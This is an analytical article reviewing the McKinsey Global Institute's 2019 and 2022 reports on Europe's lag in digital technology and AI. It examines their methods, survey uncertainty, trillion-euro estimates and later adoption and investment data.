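# McKinsey Global Institute's reports on Europe's digital and AI gap, 2019–2022

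## The McKinsey Global Institute and the debate on Europe's technology gap

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, published two reports on Europe's lag in digital technology. In *Tackling Europe's gap in digital and AI*, a discussion paper from February 2019, MGI estimated that artificial intelligence (AI) could add €2.7 trillion to European output by 2030. In *Securing Europe's competitiveness* (September 2022), MGI estimated that European companies could miss out on €2–4 trillion of value added a year by 2040 if they stayed behind in ten technologies, including AI, that almost every industry uses.

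"Technology gap" can mean that European firms use less technology than firms in the United States or China, that they invent and sell less of it, or that they invest less in it. In 2019 MGI wrote mainly about use, and in 2022 it wrote about all three. Both reports predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so the AI in them is mostly software that recognises images, makes predictions or automates office routines.

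### What MGI is and who pays for it

McKinsey set up MGI in 1990 to study economic questions that matter to companies and governments. The firm's partners pay for all of its work, according to MGI's *About us* page, and its publications are free. MGI takes no commissions from businesses, governments or other institutions. Its directors, who are also senior partners of McKinsey, make the editorial decisions together with MGI's partners. A council of McKinsey senior partners helps shape the research agenda, and consultants from McKinsey's offices work on the project teams. Sven Smit chaired MGI and led the research for the 2022 report while working as a senior partner in Amsterdam.

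MGI uses a method it calls "micro-to-macro", drawing conclusions about whole economies from details about firms and industries. For the 2022 report, its researchers compared more than 2,000 European and American companies, each with revenue above $1 billion, and used the results to explain a weakness in the wider European economy. The method can reveal problems that don't show up in national totals, such as a shortfall almost entirely confined to one or two industries.

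The method is weakest where it extrapolates from individual firms to the whole economy. If a supermarket chain uses AI to predict demand and wins customers from a rival, its sales might rise by €50 million while the rival's fall by nearly as much, so national output hardly changes. An estimate for the whole economy must therefore subtract other firms' losses from the gains of successful firms, which requires assumptions that company data cannot confirm.

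Whether MGI counts as independent depends on how the word is defined. In the 2022 report, MGI stated that no business, government or other institution had commissioned or paid for the work, and that it did not intend the report to promote the interests of McKinsey's clients. Nothing in the record contradicts this. MGI also took advice from an outside economist, Hans-Helmut Kotz of Harvard's Center for European Studies. The report opens with a chapter on areas where Europe does better than the United States, such as carbon emissions and income equality.

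The doubt concerns McKinsey's own interests more than its clients'. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *McKinsey Global Institute*, McKinsey works for companies, governments and social-sector organisations. It sells them advice on the digital and AI projects that the two reports recommend. In 2015 it bought QuantumBlack, a London data-analytics firm that became its AI consulting arm. A chief executive who reads that slow adoption of AI will cost the company money is more likely to buy such advice.

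The overlap extends to individual people. Solveigh Hieronimus, who co-wrote the 2022 report with seven others, was a member of the MGI Council and co-led McKinsey's global Center for Government. Hieronimus's article for the Brussels think tank Friends of Europe, *Long-term competitiveness and innovation can preserve the best of Europe*, set the report's findings beside a speech by European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. This is not improper, and many think tanks do the same, but the people who measured the gap also worked for a firm that earns fees from helping to close it.

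Readers should probably discount MGI's basic diagnosis only slightly for this. In April 2018, ten months before MGI's first report, the European Commission (the EU's executive) acknowledged that the EU was lagging behind China and the United States in AI investment, as Agence Europe reported in *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence*. Readers should discount the trillion-euro sums more, because they come from MGI's own models, where a small change in the assumed speed at which firms adopt a technology can move the result by hundreds of billions.

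### The studies behind the two reports

By 2019, MGI had been measuring Europe's digital lag for some years. Its 2016 study, *Digital Europe*, combined dozens of indicators into an index of firms' digital equipment, how they used it, and their workers' digital tools and skills. On this index, Europe was operating at 12 percent of its digital potential and the United States at 18 percent. Within Europe, the United Kingdom reached 17 percent, France 12 and Germany 10.

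The 12 percent figure needs careful reading because MGI treated the information and communications technology (ICT) sector as the digital frontier. Media and finance were close behind and large traditional sectors far behind, but nobody knows whether a building firm or a care home could use as much digital technology as a software company, or would gain from trying. The comparison with the United States is more reliable, since it applies the same measure to both sides. Even so, a high score does not guarantee a productive economy. Germany scored well below the United Kingdom on the index at a time when German workers produced considerably more per hour than British ones.

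MGI also tried to separate the influence of countries from that of industries. Differences between sectors explained two-thirds of the variation in digital intensity across Europe, and differences between countries explained the rest. MGI concluded that governments can affect the outcome. The same numbers also suggest that much of a country's score depends on what its economy produces, which governments cannot change quickly.

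The study's headline estimate, which set the pattern for the later reports, was that Europe could add €2.5 trillion to its gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025 if its laggards doubled their digital intensity. That was about six times the €375–415 billion a year that MGI expected from a single European market for digital services. However, MGI found a weaker link in Europe than in the United States between a sector's digital intensity and its growth in profits and wages. It attributed this partly to Europe's distance from the frontier. The weaker link could equally mean that European firms get less from the same spending, in which case doubling their digital intensity would yield less than the American pattern suggests.

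In 2017 MGI turned to AI with *10 imperatives for Europe in the age of AI and automation*, a briefing note for the Tallinn Digital Summit, where EU heads of state met company chiefs. MGI argued that Europe was making progress but trailed the United States and China, and that adoption was uneven, with the leading firms capturing most of the benefit.

MGI published the quantitative model in September 2018, in a discussion paper on AI's effect on the world economy. Its researchers simulated how fast companies would adopt five kinds of AI: computer vision, natural-language processing, virtual assistants, robotic process automation (software that carries out routine clerical steps) and advanced machine learning. They then estimated the gains from better-equipped workers, automated tasks and new products, and subtracted the costs of the transition, including displaced workers' lost income and spending.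 In the simulation, AI added about $13 trillion to world output by 2030, or 1.2 percentage points to annual growth. The February 2019 paper applied this simulation to Europe.

In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, MGI published an article called *Securing Europe's future beyond energy*. European leaders were then occupied with gas supplies and defence, and MGI warned of a slower crisis in the competitiveness of the continent's large companies. The September report expanded the article into six chapters, with country comparisons, a diagnosis of causes and proposals for action. While MGI had mostly measured how much technology European firms use in 2016 and 2019, in 2022 it began with how much large companies earn, grow and invest, and treated technology as the main reason European ones do worse.

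### European policy in 2018 and early 2019

When the first report appeared, the EU had had a digital policy for several years and an AI policy for less than a year. The digital policy was the digital single market, a programme the Commission launched in 2015 to let people and firms trade and move data across borders online as easily as at home. By the end of 2018 the EU had abolished mobile roaming charges and barred online shops from blocking customers in other member states without good reason. The economic case for the programme was that a start-up in Lisbon able to sell to the whole EU under one set of rules would have a home market comparable in size to that of a start-up in California.

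AI reached the agenda of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, after the Tallinn summit of September 2017. On 10 April 2018, 25 European countries signed a declaration of cooperation on AI, as the European Commission announced in *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Several had already announced national plans, and the signatories now agreed to work together on issues including Europe's competitiveness in AI research and deployment. The agreement was informal and attracted little notice. HIIG's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way*, an article from a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, notes that it was signed the day Mark Zuckerberg testified before the US Senate. The signatories were Norway and 24 EU member states, and the remaining member states had joined by December.

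Two weeks later, on 25 April, the Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), and raised its own AI spending to €1.5 billion for 2018–2020. The money came from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme. The Commission expected it to draw in another €2.5 billion from existing partnerships with industry, for example in big data and robotics, according to the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence* announcement. It also wanted public and private investors across Europe to put at least €20 billion more into AI research and innovation by the end of 2020. The €1.5 billion and the €2.5 billion come to a fifth of that target. The Commission depended for the rest on national governments and companies, which it could encourage to invest but had no power to compel.

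In December 2018 the European Commission and the member states presented a coordinated plan for joint action on investment, data, skills and public trust. Norway and Switzerland were also to take part, EUbusiness reported in *EUR 20 bn boost for artificial intelligence in Europe* (2018). Through the plan, the Commission wanted Europe to become the world's leading region for developing and deploying "cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI".

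MGI's paper came out two months later, when EU policymakers already accepted that a gap existed. It could add an estimate of the gap's economic cost and a view of where the main problems were. EU funds went largely to research, although the Commission also wanted to encourage firms to adopt AI. MGI's earlier work had focused mainly on the many ordinary companies that made little use of technology already on the market.

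### Terms and countries

Several terms have narrower meanings in the two reports than in everyday speech, and the first three describe stages that are easy to confuse. Adoption is a firm's decision to invest in a technology, even if only for a pilot. A bank that pays for a six-month trial of a chatbot in one branch has adopted AI. Diffusion is the spread of adoption from firm to firm over time. If 10 of a country's 100 haulage companies use route-planning software this year and 40 do so in five years, the software has diffused. Full absorption, in the 2019 paper, means that a firm uses all five of the surveyed kinds of AI across its whole workflow. An insurer that reads claims forms with AI but uses older methods to set prices and answer customers has adopted AI but is far from full absorption. A survey can therefore find that a large share of firms have adopted AI when very few have changed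 how they work.

Return on invested capital is a firm's after-tax operating profit divided by the capital invested in it, so a company that earns €12 million on €100 million of capital has a return of 12 percent. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the value of the goods and services they buy to produce it. A bakery that sells €500,000 worth of bread and spends €300,000 on flour, power and other supplies adds €200,000. Both wages and profit come out of that €200,000, so a loss of value added falls on employees as well as shareholders. GDP is the gross value added of the whole economy, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies on them.

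The reports also define "Europe" differently. In 2019 MGI used the EU-28, which still included the United Kingdom. In 2022 it used "Europe 30", the 27 remaining member states plus Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The later group therefore adds only Norway and Switzerland, whose combined output in 2019 was roughly 6 percent of the EU-28's. The change distorts economy-wide totals modestly, but it can distort company data much more because Switzerland is home to Roche and Novartis, two of the world's biggest pharmaceutical firms, and pharmaceuticals weigh heavily in the 2022 comparison with the United States.

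The €2.7 trillion and €2–4 trillion a year figures cover different areas, so comparing them does not show that the gap has widened. They also have different end dates, and the €2.7 trillion is a possible gain from AI alone, while the €2–4 trillion is a possible loss across ten technologies. The change of area also matters politically. MGI acknowledged in 2022 that the EU would have to take many of the proposed measures, ideally in coordination with its neighbours. But about a fifth of Europe 30's output comes from the three countries outside the EU, where the EU can implement few of those measures alone.

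## The 2019 paper: slow use of AI and a possible €2.7 trillion

In its February 2019 paper, MGI argued that Europe was adding an AI gap to its existing digital gap. McKinsey's 2017 digital survey had shown no improvement on the year before, when Europe was capturing about two-thirds as much of its digital potential as the United States. MGI expected companies that had been slow to adopt earlier digital tools to be slow to adopt AI as well. It estimated what AI could add to European output by 2030, both from Europe's existing position and if Europe caught up with the United States.

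### A wide gap in funding, a narrow one in use

The gap is clearest in funding. In 2016 Europe attracted 11 percent of the world's venture capital and corporate funding for AI, while the United States attracted 50 percent and China most of the rest. MGI reported that Europe's share was about the same in 2018, when China took nearly 50 percent of the funding for AI start-ups. Europe was home to about a quarter of the world's AI start-ups, so the average European one had less than half the funding of the average AI start-up worldwide. Europe also had close to six million professional developers, more than the United States, so a general shortage of programmers can't explain the funding gap.

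European and American companies differed much less in their use of the technology. MGI compared the shares of firms in each region that used each of four technologies at scale, meaning beyond a pilot. The last two columns below are this report's calculations from MGI's percentages and its sample of 650 European and 350 American firms.

| Technology used at scale | Europe (%) | United States (%) | Relative difference | Margin of error on the difference (points) |
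|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big data | 34 | 38 | 11% lower | ±6.3 |
| Advanced machine learning | 13 | 15 | 13% lower | ±4.5 |
| AI tools, such as language processing | 18 | 21 | 14% lower | ±5.2 |
| Robotics | 25 | 23 | 9% higher | ±5.5 |

MGI in effect summarized the first two rows as 12 percent less use than in the United States, and the third as a 16 percent gap. Both figures are relative. In AI tools, Europe trails the American 21 percent by three percentage points, which is a relative gap of 14 percent, and rounding probably explains the difference from 16. Reading the 16 percent as percentage points would make the gap seem about five times as wide as it is. The 12 percent is also unrelated to the 12 percent of digital potential in MGI's 2016 study.

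None of the four differences exceeds its margin of error. If European and American firms used AI tools at the same rate, two random samples of this size would quite often differ by three points. The survey is compatible with Europe being anywhere from eight points behind in AI tools to two points ahead. Distinguishing a three-point gap from chance would require about 1,300 firms on each side. These margins assume simple random samples, which business surveys rarely achieve, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

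MGI's appendix supports the same conclusion. After controlling for country and industry effects, its researchers found no broad difference in how likely European and American firms were to adopt AI. Controls for individual countries can absorb part of a transatlantic difference, so this doesn't prove that firms on both sides are equally likely to adopt it. But it does suggest that a good part of the raw gap comes from the kinds of business Europe has and from a few slow countries, rather than from a general reluctance among European managers.

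MGI found that fewer than half of European firms had adopted even one AI technology, and most of those were still running pilots. Among adopters, 5 percent in Europe and about 8 percent in the United States used the tools across roughly 90 percent of the organisation. In high-tech, the most advanced industry, 17 percent of European companies and about 22 percent of American ones had reached three-quarters of the potential use. These comparisons also favour the United States, but they rest on very few firms. In a sample of 650 where fewer than half have adopted AI, 5 percent of adopters is at most 16 companies.

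The 2019 evidence is strong for a gap in funding but thin for a gap in use. The thin evidence on use matters for the rest of the paper because MGI's estimate of output depends mainly on how many firms use AI and how thoroughly.

### What the surveys asked

MGI drew on three global surveys of companies and sectors from 2017 and 2018. The surveys covered which technologies firms used and how widely, why they invested, what held them back and how they saw their rivals.

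MGI claimed that Europe's digital gap would carry over into AI because adopting AI depends on older technology and skills. A manufacturer that still records its stock on paper, for example, has no data from which software could predict demand. Some 64 percent of European firms said that adopting AI depended on digital capabilities they already had, and 58 percent said the same of digital tools. Digitally advanced firms were 15 to 25 percent more likely to use AI. The two biggest barriers to adoption were shortages of employees who were comfortable with ICT tools and of employees who could build AI applications.

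Between 53 and 57 percent of companies without AI thought that AI users could take market share aggressively, and they feared established competitors as much as new AI companies. Yet only 15 percent of the European firms investing in AI said their main aim was to win share from competitors, compared with just over 20 percent in Asia and North America. Firms cited efficiency at least as often as growth. These findings are compatible, since a firm can invest mainly to avoid losing customers, but they leave some doubt about how strongly competition, the largest factor in the model, drives adoption.

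### From rivals' choices to €2.7 trillion

MGI's researchers began by estimating what leads a firm to adopt AI, using a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors on one outcome. Adoption by rivals was the strongest factor, with a coefficient of 0.51. MGI concluded that competition might account for half of European companies' decisions to adopt AI by 2030.

In a model like this, each firm that adopts AI puts more pressure on the others to do the same. Suppose two of a region's ten freight companies start planning their routes with AI and cut their prices. Two or three others follow to avoid losing customers, which increases the pressure on the rest. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off as only the most reluctant firms are left. A small change in the assumed strength of this pressure therefore has a large effect on how many firms have adopted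 AI by a given year.

The strength of that pressure is hard to measure. Firms in the same industry may adopt AI at the same time because they copy each other, or because a supplier has just launched a product that suits all of them. Both cases produce the same pattern in a regression on survey data, a difficulty that economists call the reflection problem. If common causes explain part of the 0.51, the model overstates how much early adopters influence other firms to adopt AI.

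From these estimates, MGI projected that 72 percent of European firms would at least be piloting AI by 2030, including 35 percent that would have reached full absorption, with all five kinds of AI in use across the whole workflow. The other 37 percent would be between a first pilot and full absorption.

MGI then converted AI use into economic output, using the categories of its 2018 world model. It estimated a gross gain of 33.2 percent of GDP and subtracted 13.8 percent for transition costs and other losses. The net gain was 19.4 percent, or €2.7 trillion in an economy of about €14 trillion. MGI's web summary rounds the percentage up to 20. The €2.7 trillion is extra annual output by 2030, not a cumulative total, and corresponds to about 1.4 percent of additional growth a year.

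Because the net gain is the difference between two large numbers, errors in either one weigh heavily on it. If the gross gain were a tenth smaller and the costs stayed the same, the net gain would fall by a sixth, or about €460 billion. If the costs were half as high again, it would fall by more than a third, to about €1.75 trillion. (These are illustrations, not MGI's scenarios.)

MGI also calculated that Europe would add another €900 billion, for a total of €3.6 trillion, if it matched the United States in the conditions that favour AI. The extra €900 billion is about 6.4 percent of €14 trillion. Spread over the 13 years from 2017 to 2030, it comes to the additional half a percentage point of growth a year that MGI reported, or slightly less with compounding.

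In MGI's model, the gap with the United States costs Europe €900 billion a year by 2030. The €2.7 trillion is what Europe would gain while keeping its current position relative to other regions. This is awkward for a paper about catching up, since three-quarters of the possible gain requires no catching up. MGI also warned that without faster adoption Europe would probably get only minimal productivity gains from AI. These claims are consistent only if the €2.7 trillion already includes a great acceleration from the few pilots of 2018, as the projection of 72 percent does.

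### Weaknesses in the estimate

MGI warned that its figures were not forecasts. They show what the model produces if firms behave as the surveys suggest and the links between AI and output hold. MGI also noted that the effect would be roughly double that of earlier general-purpose technologies in developed countries. Those technologies include steam power and electricity, so the estimate needs a lot of evidence, and in 2018 very few firms had used AI long enough to provide any.

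The firms that answered the surveys may also have differed from the rest. A company with an AI project is more likely to have someone willing to fill in a questionnaire about AI, and more likely to be optimistic about the results. If early adopters were over-represented, the model started from too high a level of use, and its estimates for ordinary firms may have included gains that only unusually capable ones achieve. In its average case, MGI itself expected the tenth of European companies that used AI most to grow three times as fast as the average firm over 15 years.

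The model defines AI narrowly. It covers the same five kinds of AI as the 2018 world model, in the form that firms knew in 2017 and 2018. A virtual assistant of that time could answer a set list of customer questions but could not draft a contract or write a working program. The estimate of AI's technical potential is therefore probably too low. If European output did rise by €2.7 trillion by 2030, much of the increase would come from tools that MGI had not modelled, so the increase would be weak evidence that the model was right.

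MGI's AI Readiness Index ranks countries by how well placed they are to benefit from AI. It combines seven factors. Three concern the whole economy: the share of work that machines could automate, the capacity to invest, and digital connections. The other four are firms' existing digital technology, innovation, workers' skills and the maturity of the local AI industry. The United States came first, followed closely by the Nordic and English-speaking countries of Europe, which ranked ahead of China. Southern and eastern Europe ranked much lower.

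MGI weighted each of the seven factors by its importance for a country's economic growth, then used the resulting index to explain which countries would grow most from AI. This reasoning is partly circular. Suppose innovation has twice the effect on growth that connections have in MGI's model. Innovation then counts double in the index, which puts the United Kingdom, Europe's leader in innovation, above Ireland, its leader in connections. The model also predicts more growth for the United Kingdom, but that prediction follows from the weights, and no country's experience could have contradicted it.

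China ranks below several European countries, even though MGI described it as one of the world's two AI leaders and reported its huge share of start-up funding. This is partly because lower wages give Chinese firms less incentive to automate. The index is therefore closer to a measure of how much a country's existing companies could gain from AI than of how strong the country is in AI.

### What European firms have done since

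The index is a better guide to which countries would adopt AI first. In 2025, 42 percent of Danish firms, 37.8 percent of Finnish firms and 35 percent of Swedish firms used AI, compared with 5.2 percent in Romania, 8.4 percent in Poland and 8.5 percent in Bulgaria, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reported that Greece and Cyprus were also near the bottom. MGI gave roughly this order, though a ranking by income or general computer use might have predicted it just as well.

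In 2017 and 2018, MGI put the share of European firms with at least one AI technology at somewhat under half. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys firms with 10 or more employees and found that 7.7 percent used AI in 2021, rising to 20 percent in 2025. MGI's figure was higher than Eurostat's 2021 figure because MGI counted pilots and its sample leaned towards large companies, while Eurostat's population consists mostly of small ones. In 2024, 41.2 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 13.5 percent of all firms in the Eurostat survey, according to Inzonex's *EU AI adoption by enterprise size*, a page of charts drawn from Eurostat data.

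AI use also grew unevenly. It barely changed between 2021 and 2023, when it stood at 8 percent, then jumped to 13.5 percent in 2024, according to the Eurostat text in EU Reporter's *Usage of AI technologies increasing in EU enterprises*. It rose another 6.5 points in 2025. The jump came after ChatGPT and similar products reached the market, and the most common use in 2025 was analysing written language, at 11.8 percent of firms. These new and much better products probably did more to spread AI than pressure from rivals, which is central to MGI's model, although that pressure may have helped once the products existed.

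To reach 72 percent by 2030, the share of all firms with 10 or more employees that use AI would have to rise by more than 10 percentage points a year from 2025, well above the 6.5 points of the latest year. For large companies, 72 percent looks reachable, particularly if pilots count. The share also depends heavily on what surveys ask. In a Eurobarometer survey published in October 2026, 42 percent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms said they used AI or "algorithmic management", which includes systems that schedule or monitor staff without any AI. Most of them called their use limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

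The projection of 35 percent of firms at full absorption looks much less likely. Full absorption requires a firm to use five kinds of AI throughout its work, and the most common single use reached only 11.8 percent of firms in 2025. The share using all five must have been lower still, and the share using all five across the whole workflow was presumably tiny. Eurostat's categories differ from MGI's, but not by enough to explain such a large gap. Firms at full absorption also have the largest projected gains in the model.

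### Recent estimates of the effect on productivity

Economists now have better data than MGI had, and their estimates are far smaller. In *AI and Productivity in Europe* (2025), Misch, Park and colleagues simulated the effect of AI in 31 European countries for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They expected it to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 1 percent over five years. In *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend*, published in November 2025, the same four economists estimated a gain of about 1.1 percent from adoption alone. They added that the gains depended on a deeper single market and well-adjusted regulation. Their estimates are not especially pessimistic, since they exceed those that the economist Daron Acemoglu made for the United States in 2024.

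MGI's 1.4 percent a year comes to about 7 percent over five years. That figure is for output, while the IMF economists' figure is for productivity. Higher productivity also attracts investment, so in standard growth models output eventually rises by about one and a half times as much as productivity. That would raise the IMF economists' figure to roughly 1.5 percent, still only about a fifth of MGI's. If anything, the gap is larger, because adoption accelerates in MGI's model and the years just before 2030 should therefore have more than an average share of the gains.

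A study of more than 12,000 European firms found that adopting AI had already brought modest benefits. It raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average, with no loss of jobs in the short run, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *How AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe*. Medium-sized and large firms gained most, as did firms that could invest in training and in intangible assets such as software and data. This supports MGI's view that AI brings the largest gains where skills and digital tools are already in place. Smaller firms that have not yet adopted AI may therefore gain less than the 4 percent average.

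Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, compared European countries from 2021 to 2025 for Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce. Labour productivity was higher where more firms used AI. The comparison used fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between countries, such as Denmark being richer than Romania. It can't rule out that a change during those years, such as a wave of investment, raised both AI use and productivity. The strongest links were with image recognition and process automation, both on MGI's 2018 list. MGI may therefore have chosen useful technologies but greatly overestimated how much they would add.

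For output to rise by 19.4 percent when 72 percent of firms use AI, the average adopter would have to produce roughly 27 percent more, assuming adopters are of typical size and other firms gain nothing. The study of 12,000 firms found a gain of 4 percent. Some of the difference may disappear as firms move from pilots to wider use, and AI systems have become far more capable since the IMF economists wrote in 2025, so the recent estimates may prove too low. But to reach €2.7 trillion by 2030, European firms would need to gain several times as much from AI as researchers have measured so far, and most would have to start using it within four years.

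## The 2022 report: ten technologies and €2–4 trillion a year at stake

MGI started its 2022 report from company accounts instead of a simulation. It compared large European and American firms, scored Europe on ten technologies and estimated what staying behind could cost by 2040. The company comparison is solid, the scores are rougher, and the cost estimate is the weakest part.

### Large companies on both sides of the Atlantic

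MGI began with 7,428 companies in McKinsey's database with headquarters in Europe or the United States and revenue above $1 billion. It dropped 4,381 that did not report invested capital, along with most financial firms, subsidiaries and state-owned companies such as railways. That left 2,222, of which 55 percent were American. The research figures come from a separate EU scoreboard of the world's 2,500 biggest research spenders.

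| Measure | Europe 30 (%) | United States (%) | Share of the gap due to technology and pharmaceutical firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on invested capital, 2014–19 | 12.5 | 15.6 | over 90% |
| Annual revenue growth, 2014–19 | 2.2 | 3.6 | over 60% |
| Capital spending relative to invested capital, 2014–19 | 9.6 | 10.4 | over 80% |
| Research spending relative to revenue, 2019 | 4.1 | 7.0 | over 70% |

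Outside technology and pharmaceuticals, European companies earned almost the same return as American ones. European carmakers earned a higher return than their American rivals and spent a larger share of their revenue on research. These results are evidence against a general failure of European management.

In information technology, European firms spent 14.6 percent of their revenue on research, compared with 12.9 percent for American firms. Europe's low overall average must therefore owe a lot to how few large firms it has in this sector, and persuading its existing software companies to spend more on research would do little to close the overall gap. In pharmaceuticals, by contrast, the share of revenue that European companies spent on research was about a quarter lower than that of American companies.

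Large Swiss companies raise some of the European averages. They earned 17.5 percent on their capital and spent 7.3 percent of revenue on research, both more than American companies. Large British companies, which are also outside the EU, lower the averages. Their revenue grew by 1.2 percent a year, and they spent 2.4 percent of it on research. The table therefore doesn't show whether the EU alone is further behind. German companies were among Europe's biggest research spenders, but their revenue grew by only 1.6 percent a year.

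MGI acknowledged that high American returns may partly reflect entrenched market positions and pricing power. A company whose customers cannot easily leave can earn higher returns by charging them more. MGI also wrote that a "possibly substantial" part of the gaps may reflect rising concentration in the United States and heavier American investment in intangible assets such as software and brands. In November 2021, large listed American companies were worth $46 trillion and European ones $21 trillion, and six technology firms accounted for almost half of the difference. MGI therefore worried more about the gaps in growth and research than about the gap in returns.

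Europe's GDP per person was about 30 percent below the American level in 2019. MGI attributed 40 percent of that gap to choices such as longer holidays, more parental leave and earlier retirement, and another 30 percent to southern and eastern Europe being less productive than the continent's core. That leaves at most 30 percent for a productivity gap between Europe's richer economies and the United States, so weak technology can explain only a fraction of the income gap.

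### How MGI scored ten technologies

The ten transversal technologies range from AI and cloud computing to new materials. MGI compared Europe with the United States and China at the innovation, production and adoption stages. It measured innovation by publications, patents and venture capital, and production by the market share, value and funding of leading companies. For adoption, it looked mainly at how widely people and firms used the technology. It divided Europe's figure on each indicator by that of the leading region, or of the second-best region where Europe led. If Europe had 18 percent of the world's best patents in a technology and the United States 56 percent, Europe scored 0.3. MGI averaged these ratios within each stage and then across the stages.

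MGI counted a score of up to 0.7 as lagging, 0.8 to 1.2 as level, and 1.3 or more as leading.

| Technology | Europe's score | Position under MGI's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| New materials | 1.3 | Leading |
| Clean technology | 1.0 | Level |
| Automation and robotics | 0.8 | Level |
| Connectivity (5G, connected devices) | 0.6 | Lagging |
| Biotechnology | 0.6 | Lagging |
| Next-generation computing (mainly quantum) | 0.5 | Lagging |
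| Applied AI | 0.4 | Lagging |
| Trust architecture (cybersecurity, blockchain) | 0.4 | Lagging |
| Cloud and edge computing | 0.3 | Lagging |
| Programming with little or no code | 0.2 | Lagging |

The report's headline is that Europe leads in two technologies and lags in eight. By the report's own thresholds, Europe leads in one, is level in two and lags in seven. MGI counted clean technology as a lead and automation as a lag, although it described Europe as "well positioned" in the latter. European industry had 271 robots per 10,000 employees in 2020, compared with 255 in the United States and 246 in China.

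The correction changes the diagnosis little, since Europe scores 0.6 or less in every digital technology except automation. But the simpler version spread more widely. Jan Mischke, a co-author of the report, repeated the count of two in McKinsey's *How does Europe's performance on transversal technologies compare to other regions?* and put Europe 30 percent below the leading region on average. The report's averages for the three stages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, so the shortfall is closer to 40 percent.

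A single score can also hide the difference between using a technology and selling it. In 2021, European companies had 47 percent of their computing infrastructure in the cloud, against 52 percent in the Americas, but six American companies took 73 percent of the world's cloud revenue and no European provider had more than 2 percent. Europe's score of 0.3 averages its high use of the cloud with its very small share of supply. A Dutch hospital that rents servers from Microsoft gets most of the benefit of cloud computing, though it depends on a foreign supplier and the profit goes to the United States. The evidence behind the scores is also uneven. MGI scored quantum computing on innovation alone because it considered the field too young for the other two stages.

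### AI: a sixfold gap that has more than doubled

Europe's AI score of 0.4 reflects strong research and weak funding. In 2019, Europe produced 21 percent of the world's peer-reviewed AI papers, just behind China at 22 percent and ahead of the United States at 15 percent. But it held 16 percent of the best AI patents, compared with 47 percent for the United States. None of the seven companies that MGI listed as AI giants was European.

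In 2020, according to MGI, private investment in AI came to about $24 billion in the United States, $10 billion in China and $4 billion in Europe. These figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, which counts private funding of AI companies, including venture capital, but not internal spending such as a carmaker's AI budget. MGI's summary nevertheless presents the sixfold American lead over Europe as a gap in investment by corporations. Venture capital also appears separately in the innovation part of MGI's score, so some of the same money is probably counted twice. The American lead was smaller over the longer period from 2015 to 2020, at a little over three to one, with the United States attracting 40 percent of external AI funding and Europe 12 percent, according to MGI's web summary.

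MGI's evidence on AI use is inconsistent. In one chart, 42 percent of European firms had adopted at least one AI technology by 2021, compared with 70 percent in China. In the chapter on AI, the figures are 46 percent for Europe, 51 percent for North America and 61 percent for China, which narrows the gap with China from 28 points to 15. The 61 percent figure comes from only 74 respondents, so its margin of error is about plus or minus 11 points. The five-point gap with North America fits the 2019 paper, in which Europe was far behind in funding but only slightly behind in use.

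The funding gap has since widened. In 2025, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies, $20.9 billion into European ones and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The American lead over Europe had grown from six to one to almost fourteen to one. From 2024 to 2025, investment rose by 160 percent in the United States, 32 percent in China and 7 percent in Europe. Europe's share of the world total was about 6 percent, which Europa Press' *Europa capta el 6% de la inversión privada mundial en IA* (2026) also reports.

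A few very large deals account for much of the American total. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 was nearly twice all private AI investment in Europe. Without that round, US investment would still have been almost twelve times Europe's. The gap in the number of companies is narrower. Stanford HAI counted 1,953 newly funded AI companies in the United States and 348 in the United Kingdom, Germany and France combined.

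Europe's apparent lead over China means little, because the index leaves out Chinese state funds. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that those funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Public money does not obviously make up for Europe's shortfall. According to the Stanford HAI chapter on policy, European governments committed about $3.7 billion in AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, while the United States spent about $20.4 billion on contracts and grants. The American figure covers more kinds of spending, so the true ratio is probably smaller.

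*US-Europe Investment Gap Widens Due to AI Surge* (Chandler, 2026) reported in September that the gap was still growing. Only one of the 64 top large language models is European, according to The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026). But Europe also earns money from the boom in ways that funding totals miss. Dutch machinery output in September 2026 was 43 percent higher than a year earlier, largely because of ASML, which makes machines for chip factories. MGI's AI score covers uses such as computer vision and speech recognition, so even a large rise in ASML's orders would not improve it.

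### Where the €2–4 trillion comes from

MGI estimated the value at stake in three ways. For the first, it used the stock-market values of the world's 5,000 largest companies to infer how much revenue growth investors expected, assuming constant returns on capital. On this basis, European companies would have €3–4 trillion less revenue a year than American ones by 2040. MGI assumed that value added is 40 percent of revenue, which gives a gap of roughly €1–2 trillion in value added a year.

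The second method starts from sales of the ten technologies, which MGI expected to reach €11–20 trillion a year worldwide by 2040. At 40 cents of value added per euro of sales, that is €4–8 trillion of value added. Europe produces 23 percent of the world's GDP, and the same share of this value added is again about €1–2 trillion.

For the third, MGI estimated that firms worldwide could gain €16–30 trillion a year by using the technologies. Europe's 23 percent share comes to €4–7 trillion.

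None of the three methods gives €2–4 trillion, although MGI wrote that the approaches "independently lead" to its result. MGI may have averaged them, since a simple average of the lower ends is €2 trillion and of the upper ends about €3.7 trillion. MGI mentions two approaches in the main text but three in the methodology box. Two of the three use the same ten technologies and the same 23 percent, so they are not independent of each other. Averaging is also hard to justify, because the second method measures what sellers of technology could lose and the third measures what its users could lose.

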